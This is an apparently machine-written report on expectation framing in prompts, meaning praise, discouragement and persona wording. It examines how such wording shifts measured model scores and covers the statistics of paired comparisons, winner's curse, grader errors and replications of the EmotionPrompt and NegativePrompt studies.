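# Expectation framing in prompts and its effect on measured model capability

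## What an expectation frame is and how it can move a test score

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Testers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for marking them. The model receives each question in a prompt, which usually includes other wording too. An expectation frame is wording that states or implies how well the model will do but gives no information that would help solve the task.

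Take a quiz question: which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon? The right answer is nitrogen, and methane is the tempting wrong one. A tester could put the question to a model in four ways:

- the question with nothing added;
- "You are excellent at planetary science," then the question;
- "You are bad at planetary science," then the question;
- "This question is very hard," then the question.

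The bare question is the neutral prompt, which serves as the baseline. The added sentences contain no facts about Titan, so they give the model no new information to reason from. If its answers to a benchmark of such questions still vary with the prompt, the tester has four scores for one model and has to work out which of them reflects what the model can do.

### Frames, instructions and hints

"Work step by step" prescribes a procedure, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can build on them. "The answer is not methane" is a hint. Neither is an expectation frame, and if either one raises a score, the increase can be explained without a theory of expectations.

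Real prompts often mix expectation frames with plain instructions. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt describing an "Accountable-Professional", an agent that takes responsibility for how a problem turns out. The prompt also includes rules telling the agent to ask for missing information, admit when a task is not feasible, and check the premises. The professional identity implies competence, but the rules are plain instructions, so a change in score under the whole prompt does not show which of them caused it.

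Some expectation frames describe the model's ability, as in "you are excellent at this". A role prompt tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an expert or a child, and leaves the expectation implicit. Many papers call this role a persona. Other frames describe the person asking ("I am a professor of physics", "I am ten years old"), which suggests a standard for the reply, or describe the task as easy, hard or unsolved. Stereotype threat is a related claim in psychology that reminding people of a negative stereotype can lower their test performance, though the similarity may be superficial.

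Text that describes the model without implying any level of ability can also change its score. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on 27 tasks with and without roles. They separated attributes relevant to a task, such as expertise, from irrelevant ones, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst cases, the irrelevant attributes lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points. *More Than Just Style* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Instructions to adopt a personality lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by between 0.85 and 5.7 points in all six conditions. A lower score under "You are bad at planetary science" is therefore weak evidence that the expectation caused the drop, unless the tester has also tried a control text of similar length and style that carries no expectation.

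### Capability and score

In this report, capability means what a model can do under the best conditions. A score is the result of applying a marking rule to the model's answers under one prompt. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) examined the concept of capability when regulators and funders were already backing capability tests. Testers observe only scores and have to infer the capability from them. They use the term elicitation for getting a model to show its full capability.

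Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far a score can depend on wording alone. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, they rewrote benchmark questions into several versions with the same meaning and gave every version to more than twenty models. They call a question brittle for a given model if the model gets some versions right and others wrong. The median share of brittle questions was 55% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. It was 20–24% on two mathematics benchmarks and a test of software-tool use. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but the models mostly failed those under every wording.

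Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly more often than randomness in the output would. On TruthfulQA, two answers by the small model Qwen-3 8B disagreed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The different wordings were paraphrases rather than expectation frames, so these figures don't measure the effect of a frame. They show that on many questions the model is close enough to the line between a right and a wrong answer for wording to decide which it gives.

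An average can hide much of this movement. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, mean accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3.0 points, but 25% of the questions became easier for the models to get right across wordings and 32% became harder. An expectation frame could also shift results on individual questions without visibly changing the mean, so testers learn more from a paired comparison of each question than from comparing two averages.

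The marking rule also affects the score. Typically, a program searches the model's text for an answer, compares it with the key and awards one point or none. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that use this rule and give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam). Under this rule, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer such as "methane".

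### Four routes from frame to score

A frame can change which knowledge the model uses. The training text contains careful sentences about Titan's nitrogen and imprecise ones about its methane, and the surrounding words affect which kind the model continues. A frame can also change whether the model answers at all, how long it works first, and whether it imitates a weaker or a stronger author.

An expectation frame might raise or lower a score by changing how much a model writes. A model told "this is very hard" might reason at greater length, which often helps, but testers limit how much a model may write. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that, under matched limits, Qwen models produced a usable answer in 398 of 450 runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, and in all 450 runs on a science test. DeepSeek models did so in 293 of 300 runs on MATH. The experiment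 did not involve expectation frames, but when about one run in nine already ends without a usable answer, as with Qwen on MATH, a frame that lengthens the reasoning could easily lower the score.

Abstention, declining to answer, is the easiest route to put into numbers. If an unanswered question earns nothing, then

**score = share attempted × accuracy among attempts.**

Here is an invented example with 100 questions. Frame A makes the model hold back answers, and Frame B makes its answers worse.

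| Prompt (invented numbers) | Attempted | Right | Accuracy among attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90 | 72 | 80% | 72% |
| Frame A | 70 | 63 | 90% | 63% |
| Frame B | 90 | 63 | 70% | 63% |

Both frames lower the headline score by nine points, so that score alone doesn't show how their effects differ. Under Frame A, the model gives fewer answers but is right more often when it does answer. If the questions it dropped are 20 of those it attempted before, it has withheld nine correct answers and eleven wrong ones. A tester who wants to know what the model can do should treat that very differently from 90 attempts of lower quality.

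A model can score lower because it attempts fewer questions, even if it is more accurate on those it attempts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right, for a score of 28.9%. GPT-4o attempted 99% and got 38% of those right, for a score of about 38%, nine points higher. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps the three-way marking.

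Training can move the same model along this trade-off. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a reward that did not punish expressions of uncertainty. The model declined 55.2% of the questions on one factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though its overall accuracy fell slightly. A sentence in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training, but a frame that lowers apparent confidence would push in the same direction. In line with this, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) finds more "I don't know" answers in models with an instilled belief that they are incapable.

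Under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining can never raise a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with students in an exam, for whom a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected value and a blank is worth zero. A discouraging frame that produces more blanks therefore lowers the score, however sensibly the model chooses which questions to skip. The effect can reverse if wrong answers lose points, as Wei and colleagues suggest. With one point off for each wrong answer, the neutral prompt in the invented example scores 54, Frame A scores 56 and Frame B scores 36, so Frame A's discouraging sentence would look mildly helpful.

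### Imitated authors

Imitation may lie underneath the other effects. A novice writing about Titan would draw on different facts from an astronomer, would decline more questions and would write less. The standard way to express this is a sum over types of author:

**P(answer | question, frame) = Σ_z P(z | question, frame) × P(answer | question, z)**

Here z is a type of author. The first factor is the weight that the question and the frame together give to that type, and the second is the chance that an author of that type would write the answer. The sum runs over all types.

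Suppose there are only two types of author, again with invented numbers. Careful authors write "nitrogen" 95% of the time and careless ones 45%. If the neutral prompt gives careful authors a weight of 80%, the chance of "nitrogen" is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45, or 85%. If "You are bad at planetary science" cuts that weight to 40%, the chance drops to 65%. If "You are excellent" raises it to 90%, the chance rises only to 90%, and more praise can't raise it above 95%. When the neutral prompt already strongly favors careful authors, a frame can lower the chance of a correct answer more than it can raise it. If both types answer a question equally well, no frame can change the chance in this way.

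The mathematics is older than its application to roles. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) used a sum over hidden "concepts" to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applied the idea to authors. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 artificial documents without author labels, each a list of statements by one of three types of author with different beliefs. After five statements, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

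Andreas also shows the effect in GPT-3, a model from the early 2020s. In one prompt Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber, and the model continues with Pat predicting that they fall at the same rate. If Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball lands first. It then correctly explains why Pat is wrong, so the physics was available to it in both cases. Andreas also recounts a result on TruthfulQA, where a prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered them to below 20%. These effects are large, but the models were old, and the prompts also contained truthful or false answers to unrelated questions, so the attribution to a professor can't explain the whole gain.

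*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides a more quantitative test. The researchers showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of a persona answering questions about whether it would say certain statements, then asked the model such questions. A Bayesian formula of this kind predicted the model's answer probabilities in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98. However, the test measured professed attitudes, such as narcissism or nihilism, rather than correct answers, and 128 examples are much stronger evidence about an author than one sentence of praise.

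Zhang and colleagues use the current form of the formula, which splits behaviour into selecting a persona and carrying it out. To get the effect of a role prompt, they multiply the shift in weight towards each persona by how well that persona does on the task, then add up the results. Since both quantities vary from task to task, the same prompt can help, do nothing or harm, and their Accountable-Professional prompt did all three on different benchmarks. Their derivation explicitly assumes that the prompt has no further influence once the persona and the task are fixed. That is doubtful for many frames. "You are bad at this" could lead to a short reply or a refusal without changing the persona.

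### What training contributes

Models learn to write like many kinds of author during pre-training, when they learn to predict the next piece of an enormous body of mostly human text. Its writers range from experts to confused people, and good prediction means continuing each text in the manner of its author. In instruction training, which comes afterwards, developers reward helpful and accurate replies, and the model settles into a default voice, the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that this later training mostly selects and refines one of the characters learned in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, finding that directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits form early in pre-training and still steer the finished model.

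By the arithmetic above, instruction training should weaken the effect of expectation frames. The sentence "You are bad at planetary science" cut the odds on a careful author sixfold, from 4 to 1 down to 2 to 3. If instruction training raises the default odds to 99 to 1, the same cut leaves careful authors with about 94% of the weight, and the chance of "nitrogen" falls by about 2 points instead of 20. But instruction training also teaches a model to act on what its prompt contains, which could make the cut larger than sixfold. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

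Describing models in terms of authors and characters is one interpretation, and its best-known statement is *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). They describe a dialogue system as playing a part, or more exactly as keeping many possible parts open and narrowing them as the text goes on. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model that agrees to think of an object does not settle on one. If it generates its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. On this view, an expectation frame narrows the range of characters but does not select a single one. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not had any instruction training, and they say it is unclear how such training affects the metaphor.

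Later work has not settled the question. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still treats persona simulation as a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories about human characters picked up arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger, which is hard to explain as choosing a coherent character. Instruction following is a simpler possible explanation, since a model that has learned to follow instructions may treat "you are bad at this" as a request for bad answers.

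Marks and colleagues draw a distinction between two kinds of mistake that makes the role-play account useful for measurement. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the writer may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Similarly, a model that gives a wrong answer about Titan under a discouraging frame may be portraying a character who is wrong, or may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. The model has the capability only in the first case. If it reliably names nitrogen under the neutral prompt, that rules out ignorance.

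## Telling a framing effect from noise

Suppose a model answers 139 of 198 questions correctly (70%) under a neutral prompt and 147 (74%) when the prompt adds "You are excellent at science". Before attributing the four-point gain to the praise, a tester has to rule out other explanations. The gain may come from run-to-run variation in the model's answers. The tester may have tried many sentences and reported only the one that scored highest. The marking program may have misread some answers, or the added sentence may have raised the score for a reason unrelated to praise.

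The number 198 is the size of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

### Standard errors and paired comparison

The 198 questions stand for all the similar questions that someone could have written, and a different 198 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Under right-or-wrong marking it depends only on the accuracy and the number of questions:

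**standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 198) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points**

Testers conventionally use a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score, which contains the true value in about 95% of samples. Here the range is roughly 64% to 76%.

When two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is √(3.26² + 3.26²), or about 4.6 points, so a difference must exceed about 9 points (1.96 × 4.6) to be significant at the 5% level. A four-point gain is well below that threshold and could easily be noise.

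But both prompts went to the same questions, and this test throws that fact away. Suppose the results differ on only 20 questions, with 14 right only under praise and 6 right only under the neutral prompt. The other 178 contribute nothing to the difference. If praise had no effect, each of the 20 would be a coin toss, and the net gain from 20 coin tosses has a standard error of √20, or about 4.5 questions:

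**paired standard error = √20 / 198 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points**

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a threshold of 4.4 points, half the earlier one, but the four-point gain is still below it. Twenty fair coin flips split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, and 15 to 5 is the least uneven split that would exceed the threshold.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever two sets of results cover the same questions, because it requires no extra data. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the results agree more often, but published tables usually don't show how often they agree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, a difference on GPQA Diamond at 70% accuracy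 would have to exceed about 6.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. One model's answers under two prompts may well disagree less often than two models' answers do, which would lower that threshold.

A true effect of 4.4 points would reach the 4.4-point significance threshold only half the time. To be detected in 80% of experiments, an effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points in the running example. Detecting a three-point effect that reliably would take about 870 questions. So even if a frame has no significant effect in an experiment on GPQA Diamond, a true effect of a few points remains quite possible.

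### Asking more than once

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so even an unchanged prompt can produce changed answers. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) report that GPT-4o got 39 of 50 reasoning questions right both before and after they renamed the answer options. Yet 11 answers had changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers. Without that repeat, a tester would have attributed all 11 changes to the new labels.

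They therefore measure a wording effect by counting the answer changes beyond those that occur when the same prompt is repeated exactly. For 18 model versions, new labels changed answers 6.7 points more often than repetition did. For another 13, which they ran without specifying how random the output should be, the excess was 0.7 points. The two groups contain different models, so this comparison doesn't show that the randomness setting caused the difference.

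Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5, but those figures use a variance of 1/9 where Miller's own assumptions give 1/12.) Even the lower figure is above the running example's 6.3 because Miller assumes much less stable answers. Wang finds that, once the comparison is paired, variation in the answers is typically larger than variation from the choice of questions, so repetition is often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and pairing plus averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

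Ten answers to one question don't tell a tester as much as answers to ten different questions. Treating all 1,980 answers as independent would give a standard error of one point for a single score, which is far too small if the aim is to learn about science questions in general. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the model's randomness, isn't a safe way to reduce noise. Miller shows that it can turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right, which changes what the tester is measuring and can increase the variation between questions.

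The number of runs needed to tell a framing effect from noise depends on what is being measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and differences between runs of the same prompt accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and differences between runs for 34%, so if each prompt had been run only once, a difference in the number of ideas between two prompts would mostly have been chance.

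### The best of many prompts

A tester who wants the most a model can do has good reason to try many prompts. Suppose there are 18 encouraging sentences, and all of them leave the model's true accuracy at 70%. Their scores will still scatter, and one will come out on top. The largest of 18 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.82 standard errors above the middle:

**expected overstatement = 1.82 × 3.26 ≈ 5.9 points**

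The winning sentence would appear to raise the score to about 76%, even though it has no effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for 4 candidates to 1.77 for 16.

The figure of 5.9 points assumes that the 18 errors are independent, but they are correlated if all the prompts are tested on the same questions. When the 198 questions happen to suit the model, all 18 scores go up together, so only the part of the error specific to each prompt affects which one scores highest. If the results for any two prompts differ on 20 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.26 points, of which each prompt contributes 2.26 / √2, or 1.60. The expected overstatement is then 1.82 × 1.60, or about 2.9 points, which is still most of the four-point gain in the running example.

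Repeatedly selecting prompts on the same questions inflates their scores further. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, four candidates at a time, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the results on 600 other questions. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

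The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on a second, held-out set. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that these questions serve a different purpose from the test set in ordinary machine learning. Trying out prompts doesn't train the model, so the model can't learn the answers. The held-out questions keep the tester's choice of prompt from biasing the reported score.

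In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) told coding models to develop several approaches and implement the best. In an exploratory analysis, this seemed to raise success on hard tasks by 4.8 points. On held-out runs, the gain shrank to 0.4 points, and the tasks they had labelled hard were no longer hard.

There are only 198 questions, and setting half of them aside would make the standard error √2 times as large. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, partly avoid this problem by splitting the questions many times. In each split, they use one part to decide how much weight each shortlisted prompt gets and the other part to get the scores, and then they average over the splits. The result estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a prompt works, rather than how well one prompt that won by luck did.

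Comparing all 18 sentences with the neutral prompt, instead of picking one, also raises the risk of a false alarm. Each comparison has a 5% chance of one, so if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. The real figure is somewhat lower because they share one neutral run. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 18 tests, each result then has to be about three standard errors from zero, which raises the threshold for a paired comparison from 4.4 points to 6.8. This is strict, but a tester who names one comparison in advance doesn't need to correct for the other 17.

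### Control text

Even a difference that passes every test for noise shows only that the two prompts have different effects. "You are excellent at planetary science" makes the prompt longer, mentions planetary science and praises the model. A control sentence, "This question comes from planetary science", has the same number of words and names the same subject but sets no expectation. If both sentences raise the score by five points, the praise made no difference. Comparing the framed prompt with the control prompt, again question by question, isolates the effect of the expectation.

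Weinberger and Hozez used this kind of control in a study of effort and cost. Asking for several approaches multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 across six open models. A prompt that restated the task produced about as much reasoning as the original, so the prompt's extra length couldn't explain the increase. However, one control sentence may not be enough for an expectation frame, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even irrelevant details can lower scores. Several controls with different wordings would show how much scores vary without praise or discouragement.

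### What counts as passing

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested how the scoring standard affects conclusions about prompts. They put all 198 GPQA Diamond questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, 100 times per question under each of four prompts. The standard prompt included a line telling the model how to format its answer, and a second prompt left that line out. The other two opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

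Each question was scored against three separate pass marks: correct in all 100 tries, in at least 90, and in at least 51. Under the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored only 5 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing when it had to be right every time, a gap that could easily be chance. It scored 22 points above guessing when it needed only a majority.

| Difference in questions passed, in points | Model | 100 of 100 | At least 90 | At least 51 |
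|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format line minus no format line | GPT-4o | +8.6* | +5.6 | +1.5 |
| | GPT-4o mini | +12.1* | +10.1* | −1.5 |
| "Please" minus "I order" | GPT-4o | 0.0 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| | GPT-4o mini | −1.5 | −0.5 | +6.6* |

*Below the usual 5% limit, before any correction for the number of tests.*

So the format line matters a great deal when the model must answer a question correctly every time, but not at all when a majority of correct answers is enough. A model that gets a question right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row. At 99%, the chance falls to 37%. A prompt that causes one extra slip in a hundred tries can therefore make the model fail many questions under the strict standard without changing its majority answers. The slips may be wrong answers, or right ones in a form that the marking program didn't recognize.

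The one starred result for politeness is less reliable. Its p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the wording made no difference, is 0.006. This is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0083 for the six politeness comparisons, but above the limit of 0.0014 for all 36 comparisons that Meincke and colleagues ran. GPT-4o's results also leaned in the opposite direction under the same standard. Without a replication, the starred result looks like chance.

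Wording seems to change the answers to particular questions here, in both directions, with almost no effect on the average. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often after "Please" than after "I order", and a different question 63 points less often. Meincke and colleagues didn't correct these comparisons for multiple testing, and about two of the 198 questions would reach the 1% significance level by chance. But of the 20 largest gaps they list, 17 would remain significant even after a correction for 198 tests.

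Every request in the experiment, including the baseline, came with the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." This instruction praises the model, so none of the four prompts was neutral. Meincke and colleagues found no evidence that removing it noticeably changed average performance, though they acknowledge that it may change performance on individual questions.

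### Errors in reading off answers

Much of the older evidence that models are sensitive to wording comes from grading programs that accept only certain forms of answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) contains an extreme case. All 800 of the model's answers were correct, but the program marked some wrong because they included a source marker, which the prompt had asked for and the program treated as part of the answer. A misleading hint changed only how often the model added the marker. It did so more often with the hint, so the number of answers graded correct fell from 154 of 400 to 0 of 400, an apparent loss of 38.5 points.

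*FAER* (2026) reports a subtler case. On 512 questions with numerical answers, accuracy was 77.3% with an old prompt and 84.6% with a new version that had an added ending. A better program for extracting the numbers raised these scores to 85.7% and 85.0%, turning the new prompt's seven-point advantage into a slight disadvantage. The two prompts still produced different numbers on 80 of the questions, so the wording did affect the model's answers, but not its average accuracy.

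Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors explain most reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings of the instructions. When they took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

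Their human check complicates the conclusion. Annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions under all 12 wordings. The answers were all right or all wrong on only 52% of the questions. Better marking makes the average stable, but on this benchmark, whether the model answers correctly still changes with the wording for nearly half the questions.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Brittlebench*, that even frontier models are fragile. They changed the wording of eight benchmarks without changing the task. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos and similar damage to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, and paraphrases lowered it by 0.4. The category closest to expectation frames adds text such as personas and emotional phrases. It lowered scores by 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 for GPT-5 and 14.8 for the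 small Llama 3.1 8B.

These losses are probably overestimates. Each is the drop under the worst wording in its category, and picking the worst of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate the drop. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. Both they and Hua and colleagues find that paraphrasing has little effect on most models' average scores, so their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. GPT-5 is an exception in *Brittlebench*, where it lost 5.7 points to paraphrases while running with minimal reasoning.

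Using a language model as the judge adds a source of error, because its verdicts vary with the model chosen and the wording of its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds that ignoring this variation made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology.

### Scores near the ceiling

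If a model already answers 194 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly, a frame can add at most four correct answers. Even if it adds all four and loses none, the gain would fail the paired test, because four changed answers would all go the same way 12.5% of the time if the frame had no effect. A significant gain needs at least six changed answers, so no frame can show one once the neutral score is above 97%. A discouraging frame has more room to move the score, but a model that answers nearly everything correctly tends to be far from a wrong answer on most questions, so a small effect won't change those answers.

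Satla and Nagaraj ran into this ceiling when they asked models to correct wrong answers that were attributed either to the model itself or to another model. All 34 model versions in the comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test could not have revealed an effect of the label in either direction. Satla and Nagaraj therefore decline to treat this result as evidence that models correct equally well on new tasks.

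A high score can also make wording look more important than it is. Romanou and colleagues attribute over half the variance on MMLU and GPQA to wording, and suggest that many models now have similar command of the material. But as accuracy approaches 100%, the total variance shrinks, so wording can account for a larger share of it while changing fewer answers. The points gained or lost under an expectation frame are therefore more informative than its share of the variance.

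### The expectations of human raters

When a test relies on people's ratings instead of an answer key, an expectation can affect the score without reaching the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned 162 people to one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page first described the model either accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker model. Participants then used it to generate an image, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms.

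People who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, and those who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The descriptions also affected how people worked. On the acronym task, those expecting a strong model sent more and shorter messages, while those expecting a weak one collaborated more.

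GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work depended on the model people had actually used. Moving up one tier of model raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Moving up one step in the description raised it by 0.14, which was not significant (p = 0.28). This result does not rule out an effect, since the p-value implies a plausible range from about −0.1 to 0.4. The scoring was also noisy. GPT-5's marks correlated with human marks at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for multiple tests, though the gap in initial intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after a fair amount of correction.

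They recommend hiding the model's identity from raters or measuring what the raters expect. The same precaution applies when people judge answers produced under different frames, because a rater who sees that the prompt called the model an expert may also be influenced by the frame.

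## Praise, encouragement and criticism of the model's ability

The simplest expectation frame is a sentence that praises or doubts the model's ability, such as "You are excellent at this" or "This is beyond you". Researchers began testing such sentences in 2023. Two early papers reported large gains, one from encouragement and the other from belittlement, and in both the main figure was the best result from many sentences tested.

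### EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, introduced EmotionPrompt, a set of 11 sentences to add after a task instruction. One of them, "This is very important to my career", raises the stakes but implies nothing about ability. Others, with wording such as "believe in your abilities", are closer to expectation frames. The researchers tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 45 tasks with and without the sentences. The tasks included 24 simple ones from Instruction Induction, such as putting a word into the plural, and 21 harder ones from the BIG-Bench collection.

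In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of experiment with ten discouraging sentences and five models. Half the sentences belittle the model's ability, for example "You've never been particularly good at this, have you?" The rest compare the model with others who did better, or express the writer's jealousy, regret or boredom.

| Average score across models | Neutral | Mean of all sentences | Best sentences ("max") |
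|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionPrompt: Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.7 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| EmotionPrompt: Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 48.0 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| EmotionPrompt: BIG-Bench | 10.2 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| NegativePrompt: Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 56.1 | 54.4 | 62.0 |
| NegativePrompt: Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 59.5 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
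| NegativePrompt: BIG-Bench | 14.3 | 15.0 | 18.4 |

Li and colleagues claimed relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. Wang and colleagues claimed 12.89% and 46.25% on the same benchmarks. All four figures can be reproduced, but only from the "max" results.

The 115% is the mean of two very different gains. With task instructions written by people, the best sentences raised the BIG-Bench average from 10.2 to 11.9, or 17%. With instructions written by a program, they raised it from 2.4 to 7.5, or 213%. The second gain is about five points on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means human expert performance. Even after it, the program's instructions scored lower than the human instructions did without any added sentence.

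The mean over all sentences is a fairer measure, and it barely changes in most rows. It also hides both gains and losses. Without worked examples, EmotionPrompt raised Vicuna's average on Instruction Induction by 5.7 points and lowered GPT-4's by 1.8.

With five worked examples in the prompt, the discouraging sentences in the table raised every model's average score by 2.3 to 8.1 points, a result that doesn't depend on selecting the best scores. But the encouraging sentences also raised scores in that setting, and the discouraging ones lowered them slightly when there were no examples. If belittling a model made it work harder, it's hard to see why it would do so only with examples. In both experiments the added sentence came between the instruction and the examples, and perhaps any sentence there would have helped. Neither paper reports a control sentence that could settle this.

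With neutral prompts, Llama 2 averaged 33.5 on the 24 Instruction Induction tasks in the first paper and 54.9 in the second. Different model sizes or settings may explain this 21.4-point gap, but it is more than four times the largest mean effect in the table, which is a reason to interpret the effects cautiously.

Wang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA and scored each answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness, so "I don't know" counts as true but uninformative. They say that the discouraging sentences improved both, but in their figures only Flan-T5-Large became more informative. Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.47 on average, while its informativeness fell from 0.31 to 0.21. ChatGPT's truthfulness rose from 0.72 to 0.74, and its informativeness fell from 0.34 to 0.31. Vicuna and ChatGPT probably gave fewer definite answers. In *Training language models on first-person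 reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, models trained to believe they were incapable also said "I don't know" more often, but made no more errors.

### The retest on 750 tasks

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, recalculated the EmotionPrompt gains from the means instead of the maxima. For instructions written by people, the relative gain over the neutral scores was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% overall.

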